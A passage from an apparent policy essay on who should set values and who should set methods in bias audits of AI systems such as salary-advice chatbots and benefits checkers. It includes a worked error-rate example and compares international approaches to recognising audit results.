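2. A value choice that binds other people needs public authority.
3. Measuring the differences needs technical skill.
4. Public bodies should therefore declare the values, and technical bodies should write the methods.

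For salary advice, a legislature could prohibit unjustified differences by sex and let a regulator set a limit. The regulator would consult users and employment specialists before choosing a figure, such as $1,000. A standards organisation would write the test, and an independent auditor would run it. California's abandoned plan for a state commission to write auditors' standards would have provided part of this arrangement.

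The most serious objection is that choosing a measure is itself a value choice. Suppose a legislature requires a benefits checker to be equally accurate for disabled people and everyone else. The checker gives these results:

| | Disabled users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly told they do not qualify | 20 of 100 who qualify | 5 of 100 who qualify |
| Wrongly told they qualify | 5 of 100 who do not | 20 of 100 who do not |
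| Total wrong answers | 25 of 200 (12.5%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |

The checker passes if the technical body measures total errors but fails badly if it measures wrongful refusals, because disabled people who qualify are four times as likely to be wrongly refused as others who qualify. A statistician who chose total errors would be treating a lost benefit as no worse than a wasted application, without legislators having voted on that judgment.

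This objection is a good reason not to let technical bodies choose the measure alone, but the work can still be divided. The technical body should calculate how each measure would affect people and let the regulator choose. The regulator could then decide that wrongful refusals matter most and publish its reasons. The technical body would still make the choices that affect only how precisely the auditor measures the gap, such as how to randomise the order of names. If choosing one competent method over another would shift mistakes from one group to another, the regulator should make that choice.

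The protocol that Jafta and colleagues propose already divides the work this way, since the regulator decides who is comparable. For example, location can be a good reason to charge more for flood insurance but a bad reason to lower someone's credit score. They also want auditors to report how the verdict would change if the regulator had allowed slightly more or less local variation. The public could then see whether a failure depended on one debatable choice.

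Technical advisers could still influence the regulator by leaving out an option or describing it unfavourably. Publishing the results under the rejected measures would make this easier to detect. The division cannot stop a government from choosing a narrow definition of bias, as the federal purchasing rules show, but it can keep the measurements available to people who disagree with that definition.

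### One product in many countries

A chatbot may need to give a man and a woman different answers in one country and the same answer in another. If a 20-year-old man and woman in Texas ask what car insurance will cost, different estimates may be accurate, because insurers there can use sex to set prices. In Germany insurers cannot, so different estimates would be wrong. A single worldwide rule on whether estimates can differ by sex would produce bad advice in one of the two places.

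Countries could respond in three ways:

- **One global minimum.** All countries would ban a short list of clear faults, such as lower salary figures for women with the same experience. This would be cheap to apply and would protect people in countries with weak laws. But governments would probably agree only on the least demanding rules, and they disagree about whom to protect. Northern Ireland's discrimination law covers political opinion, for example, while Great Britain's Equality Act does not list it.
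- **Local standards.** Each country would set its own limits, so its voters would keep control over value choices. Large developers could manage this more easily than a small careers charity could.
- **Mutual recognition of audits.** Countries would accept one another's test results but apply their own limits. The United States and the European Union do something similar for medicines. They rely on each other's factory inspections, but each still decides which medicines to approve.

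Conflicting rules could also affect a company's sales. OMB's 2025 guidance suggests that US agencies may ask vendors about any changes made to comply with regulation by another government, whether a US state or a foreign country. A developer that reduced a gap to satisfy Colorado or the EU might therefore have to explain the change when bidding for a federal contract. The guidance does not prohibit such changes, but the question could discourage them.

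Mutual recognition is the most promising arrangement for salary advice because it lets countries accept the same audit results while setting their own limits. An auditor in Dublin could report that a chatbot's salary advice differs by 1% between women and men. A country with a 0.5% limit would fail the chatbot and a country with a 2% limit would pass it, without either repeating the test. A short list of global minimum requirements could also apply.

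An audit's results would apply in another country only if the test covered the people who use the system there and the questions they ask. An audit in English with the names Claire and Daniel would be weak evidence about the advice a woman named Ayşe gets in German. A German regulator could accept an Irish auditor's method and still require new questions, names and answers.
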